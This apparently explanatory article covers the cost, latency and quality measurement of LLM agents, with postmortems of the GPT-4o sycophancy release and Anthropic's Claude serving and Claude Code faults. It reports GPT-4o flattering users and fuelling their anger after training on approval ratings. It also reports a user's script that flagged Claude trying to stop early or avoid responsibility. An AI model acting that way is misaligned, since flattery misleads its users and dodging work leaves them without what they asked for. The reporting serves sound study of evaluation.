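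The largest cost differences remain after this correction. Even if only the more expensive browsing run was counted twice, it would still have cost 4.6 times as much as the cheaper one. In customer service, Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* lists o4-mini at 56% accuracy for $11.36 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% for $180.49. Opus would still have cost about eight times as much if only its run was counted twice. Smaller cost differences may not be real. The page's costs also ignore discounts for cached input, which could lower a real bill considerably.

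Liu also found a problem with some of the accuracy figures. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended airline conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the software graded only 51% of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. Grading all of them closed a 13-point gap with an agent designed for the benchmark. This kind of error also raises the measured cost per successful task, because it leaves out successes but still counts their costs.

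### Newer results for customer service

Princeton University's *HAL* has stopped adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, a newer project, reports quality and cost for whole agent systems.

OpenRouter is a more useful source for the shop. It passes requests to many model providers and repeatedly runs the airline section of *τ²-Bench* on the same live services its customers use. These four models were among the best for their cost as of 20 November 2026. The last two columns add an assumed cost for repairing each failure.

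| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Minutes per task | With $5 repairs | With $50 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | $0.39 | 6.2 | $1.39 | $10.39 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 79.5% | $0.22 | 11.8 | $1.25 | $10.47 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 77.9% | $0.015 | 6.3 | $1.12 | $11.07 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 75.8% | $0.009 | 1.9 | $1.22 | $12.11 |

GPT-5.1 costs 43 times as much per task as GLM 5.3 Flash for a success rate 4.2 points higher. If each repair costs $5, MiMo-V2.6-Flash is the cheapest overall, but if each costs $50, GPT-5.1 is. The success rates of the other three models vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the order could easily change. The shop would need to redo the calculation with success rates from its own refund tasks before choosing a model.

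### Repeated tests of live services

Independent testers also measure the speed of model services over time. Artificial Analysis sends requests every six hours, using inputs of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and tasks that take several turns. It publishes averages over the past five days. A failed request counts as a speed of zero, so a service can't look fast by rejecting difficult requests.

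A provider could cheat by recognising the tester's requests and running them on better hardware. Artificial Analysis forbids this and checks for it by sending identical requests from separate accounts. However, it tests from one location in the United States and takes the median of each run's samples, which may not change even if one request in ten takes a minute. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, which would reveal such delays.

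Location affects latency in ways that are hard to predict. *WANSpec* (2026) measured the time to first token of Claude 3 Haiku between data centres around the world, with 40 requests every 15 minutes for three days. Nearby data centres were usually faster, but sometimes a request to another continent got its first token sooner than one within the same region.

Dedicated servers can make waits more consistent. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that waits varied less on dedicated servers than on shared ones from the same provider, but the dedicated servers cost more because the provider charged by the minute. At 500 refund requests a week, the shop would mostly be paying for idle servers. It can use published measurements to rule out slow services, then time its own requests from its own location.

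### Limits and alerts

A limit keeps a single conversation from running out of control. In one of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o mini tried to book a ticket with payments that didn't add up to the price. The tool rejected the booking, and the model repeated the same call dozens of times until it reached the 200-step limit. If 99% of successful refunds in the offline suite take 14 calls or fewer, the shop could stop the agent after 20 calls and hand the conversation to staff. It should also limit the time and money spent on each conversation. If the time runs out during a payment, the software must check the refunds table before retrying.

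Alerts should catch changes that affect many conversations, so averages make poor triggers because a single conversation can move them. Suppose the shop has 70 refund conversations a day at $0.14 each, or $9.80 in total. One runaway conversation that costs $10 would double the day's average, even if the other 69 were normal. The shop can track the median cost to detect a general rise, and total spending to protect its budget.

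Counting the replies that take longer than, say, 8 seconds is easier than tracking a latency percentile that fluctuates. As with quality alerts, the team has to balance false alarms against slow detection, and it should set the threshold higher because delays come in bursts. The right threshold also depends on how long users will wait, which teams can learn from the slowdown experiments described earlier.

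The team should check quality alongside each of these figures, because a product can become cheaper and faster by doing less. Suppose a new version of the refund agent hands 30% of customers to staff instead of 10%. Spending on the model falls from $0.14 to $0.11 per task, and the average conversation gets shorter. But at $5 per hand-off, the total cost per task rises from $0.64 to $1.61. Offline scores may not reveal the problem either. OpenRouter points out that an agent that changes nothing passes every τ²-Bench task in which the correct response is to refuse and the grader requires no particular wording. In Claude Code, changes to latency and caching reduced quality, as the next section describes.

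### Comparing the forecast with the live figures

Before release, the shop can use its offline tests to forecast live costs, but it has to weight the tasks by how often customers make each kind of request. Suppose handling a simple refund costs $0.10 and handling a disputed delivery costs $0.40. If the suite contains equal numbers of each, the average is $0.25. If disputes make up 10% of live requests and simple refunds make up the rest, the forecast should be $0.13 per request.

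The forecast should also be a range. *TokenCast* compared ranges predicted by the agent's own model with ranges adjusted using past runs. The adjusted ranges were wider, but they scored better overall because fewer results fell far outside them.

Suppose the offline tests of a new version average eight calls per refund, each with 14,000 cached tokens, 880 new ones and 200 output tokens. Each refund then costs $0.14 at the Opus 5 prices above. After release, the average rises to $0.22 with the same number of calls and tokens, because the cached share of the input has fallen from 94% to 82%. In a typical live conversation, one of the eight calls comes after the stored text has expired, which adds about $0.08. Adding realistic pauses before the simulated customer's replies should make the next forecast more accurate.

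Other mismatches point to other causes.

| Live figures compared with the forecast | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Same tokens, higher cost | Cache use and prices |
| More calls per task | Failing tools, retries and harder requests |
| More tokens per call | Longer conversations and larger tool results |
| Costs as expected for each type of request, but higher overall | The mix of requests |
| Longer time to first token, same speed afterwards | Queues, distance to the server and longer inputs |
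| Lower cost and shorter times | Refunds not completed and conversations handed to staff |
| Logged cost exactly twice the forecast | Calls counted twice |

Liu suggests checking for the last of these by comparing the total over all log entries with the total over only the outermost entry for each call. The shop should also compare its logged costs with the provider's invoice every month, because the offline and live figures may match while sharing the same counting error.

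## Reports of failures that the tests missed

Some faults pass every test a company runs and reach its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such episodes, one involving ChatGPT and two involving Anthropic's Claude models.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

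The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores the answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct and safe, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

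The combined model also generally did well in offline tests, including those of behaviour, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the staff who try each new model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody identified sycophancy as the problem, and some testers were more worried about tone and style.

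The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because its measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings, like engagement measures, can rise just because a model pleases its users.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a vague warning, and it trusted the metrics. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feeling, and that a large set of measurements can easily seem complete. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

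It is harder to judge how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease at the time, because it doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, an update that worries them has a 23% chance of being bad. That might not justify cancelling a release, but it would justify spending a few days looking for the cause. For example, testers could ask the model the same question twice, with opposite opinions in the prompt, and check whether it agrees with both.

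After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Live monitoring revealed the fault quickly, probably because it was obvious and affected a huge number of people.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to manual testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

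### Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

In the second case, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a month of poor answers to three faults in the systems that run Claude, rather than to any change in the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

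On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers introduced a second fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token. Before choosing, the software narrowed the options to the most probable tokens, using a fast approximate method to find them. A bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. Anthropic had unknowingly masked the bug with a workaround in December 2024, then removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

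Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety tests and manual checks on such changes, and released them to a small group first. These steps did not reveal the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

By a rough calculation, a benchmark would probably have missed the first fault. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally completes 70% of a benchmark's tasks, but only 35% when requests go to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score would drop by 0.28 points, which is too small to detect on 500 tasks, where the standard error is about 2 points. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the score would drop by 5.6 points, but only a test run during that hour would show it.

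About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others had no trouble. Users' reports contradicted one another, and each of the three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The developer Willison (2025) remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, which may help explain the delay. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access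 to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic corrected the output fault on 2 September and the routing fault on 4 September. It also removed the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users had reported problems with Opus 3. It then developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live servers. It switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, although this is slightly less efficient.

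The shop could hardly have detected the routing fault by itself in early August. It would have needed about 370 separate conversations for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and one odd answer among 370 would not have stood out.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three changes to Claude Code caused the third episode. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the program look frozen to some users. Its offline tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests had therefore detected the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) includes this change among those the tests failed to catch, which doesn't fit Anthropic's account.

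Anthropic had announced the change in the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium effort. It restored the higher default on 7 April, after users said they would rather lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead it deleted the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing cached text, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

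This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

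The third change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to write too much, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions to see what effect each had. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

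Detecting a drop this small takes a large suite. If rerunning a test changes the result on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's experiment, a team needs about 1,100 tasks, each run once on both versions, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. Anthropic doesn't report how many tests it ran or how large they were. With enough tests, one will show a 3% drop by chance, although a drop in both models on the same test is less likely to be luck.

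### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Each change affected different users at different times. The first affected people who kept the default effort, and the second affected those who returned to old sessions. The two overlapped for 12 days. The length limit began six days after the second was fixed, so users who had seen one problem fixed soon had another.

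A large effect on a small group can also disappear in an overall average. Suppose 5% of sessions go idle for more than an hour, and the bug lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only to 79%, which could look like random variation. A team would find the 20-point gap only if it thought to compare resumed sessions with the rest.

To prevent a repeat, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as customers, and that it would run a broad suite of tests for each model on every edit to the standing instructions. It would also gradually release changes that might reduce quality, allowing more time to observe their effects.

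### Users' analysis of their own logs

Some users tried to measure the decline themselves. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on 2 April with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) gives the full text of the complaint in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

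Claude read files 6.6 times for every edit from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 times from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. These are sensible to measure, since an agent that edits code without reading it is more likely to break something. Anthropic could track them across all its users without anyone having to judge the code.

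However, the comparison is weak evidence of a decline. The logs come from one user's projects, and Claude had deleted most of the logs from January. Judging from the percentages, the early period had only about 1,200 edits and the later one about 15,000. The number grew because the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, on more projects, and the new work may have needed less reading per edit. The largest weekly fall, from 21.8 reads per edit to 6.3, also came in early February, which the analysis counts as part of the good period.

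Another of its figures comes from a script that detected Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote it in response to that behaviour, adding phrases as incidents occurred, so the lack of earlier detections is weak evidence that the behaviour was new. Claude also wrote the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Claude can no longer do careful work.

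The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that this change affected only the display and the logs on users' computers. He pointed to the lower default effort and to a setting introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason. The February setting fits the timing better than the lower default, because the estimated length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by two thirds before the default changed in March. But the user who wrote the analysis replied that the problem persisted with that setting off and effort at its maximum. The logs are decent evidence that Claude's behaviour changed for this user, but they don't show why.

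The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and stop two weeks before the length limit was introduced. InfoQ therefore overstates the match when it writes that the reported symptoms closely fit Anthropic's three causes.

Public benchmarks were not much help either. On 12 April, the company behind the benchmark BridgeBench announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, as VentureBeat reports, and a single answer could account for most of that drop.

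A daily tracker by a company called Marginlab made the opposite error. According to StanAngeloff in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, it showed nothing unusual on 6 April, although the lower effort and the caching bug were both still in place. In an earlier discussion, a co-creator of SWE-bench had objected that the tracker apparently ran only 50 tasks once a day. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, had confirmed in the same discussion a separate harness fault from 26 to 28 January. With only 50 tasks, the difference between two days' scores has a standard error of about 5 points, again assuming that 13% of results change at random. Short benchmark tasks also wouldn't trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause.

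### What missed each fault and what found it

| Fault | Time until the fix began | Evidence that missed it | Evidence that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 3 to 4 days | Offline tests, safety tests and the A/B test; staff testers had only a vague concern | Monitoring and user feedback after release |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Benchmarks, checks by hand and small first releases | Users' reports, then an investigation |
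| Stray characters and syntax errors | Up to 8 days | The same | The same |
| Wrong choice of next token | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and 18 for Opus 3 | The same | The investigation for Haiku 3.5; users' reports for Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | 34 days | None; offline tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted | Users' complaints |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Users' reports, then an investigation |
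| Length limit | 4 days | Several weeks of internal tests | A broader offline suite |

Several methods missed most of these faults, often for the same reason, even though the usual argument for combining methods is that one will catch what another misses. In the GPT-4o case, neither the offline tests nor the A/B test measured sycophancy. The reviews, automated tests and staff use that missed the caching bug probably all involved too few sessions that someone had left for an hour and then resumed. Changing the conditions of an existing test is more useful to a team than adding a fifth test with the same gap. For example, the shop could have some of its simulated customers stop replying for two hours in the middle of a refund.

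The evidence that the methods tend to miss the same faults comes from the companies' explanations of why each test missed them. The number of failures alone isn't enough, since even independent methods will occasionally all miss the same fault.

The methods sometimes complemented one another. Few users could have known that the length limit was to blame, but their complaints prompted the investigation in which Anthropic's broader suite exposed it. Staff testers in the GPT-4o case noticed something that the numbers did not show. Their concern would have been more useful if OpenAI had followed it up with a specific test.

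Users' reports were crucial in all three episodes, but they took time to reveal the problems, and users often misidentified the cause. Anthropic credits people who submitted feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. A team can make such reports more useful by automatically attaching the trace and a record of which server answered and how long the session had been idle. The team could then compare a jump in complaints with its log of changes. That comparison might have led Anthropic to the traffic change of 29 August sooner.

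A small shop can't rely on user reports as much as Anthropic can. A fault in 0.8% of 500 weekly refund requests affects four customers a week. If one in ten of them complains, the shop will receive roughly one complaint every two and a half weeks, and it will take months to see a pattern.

### How far to trust the companies' reports

The companies involved wrote these accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the data. Their first statements also left out important facts. In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback but didn't mention the testers' concerns or the good A/B results. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the Sonnet 4 fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Its full report later put this at 16% of requests in the worst hour and 30% of Claude Code users.

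In the 2026 case, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but denies deliberately degrading its models. The published evidence can't settle the motive, because lower effort and shorter answers reduce both waiting times and the company's costs.

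It is also unclear when the fixes reached all users. Anthropic dates the return to higher effort to 7 April, but the Claude Code changelog for that day, as VentureBeat describes it, lists business customers and those who pay by use, so individual subscribers may have waited longer. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found the length instructions in place after Anthropic announced their removal.

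These reports also cover only failures that someone noticed. If a fault makes a few customers give up without complaining, nobody may ever investigate it. Companies have little reason to publish an account of each fault that their tests stopped, so the reports can't show how often testing works. Given the seven faults that the tests missed, they would have caught 93% of the total if they had stopped 93 others, but only half if they had stopped seven.

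A team can estimate this rate for its own product by putting old faults back into a test copy and counting how many its tests catch. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it gave its automated code reviewer the change that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.
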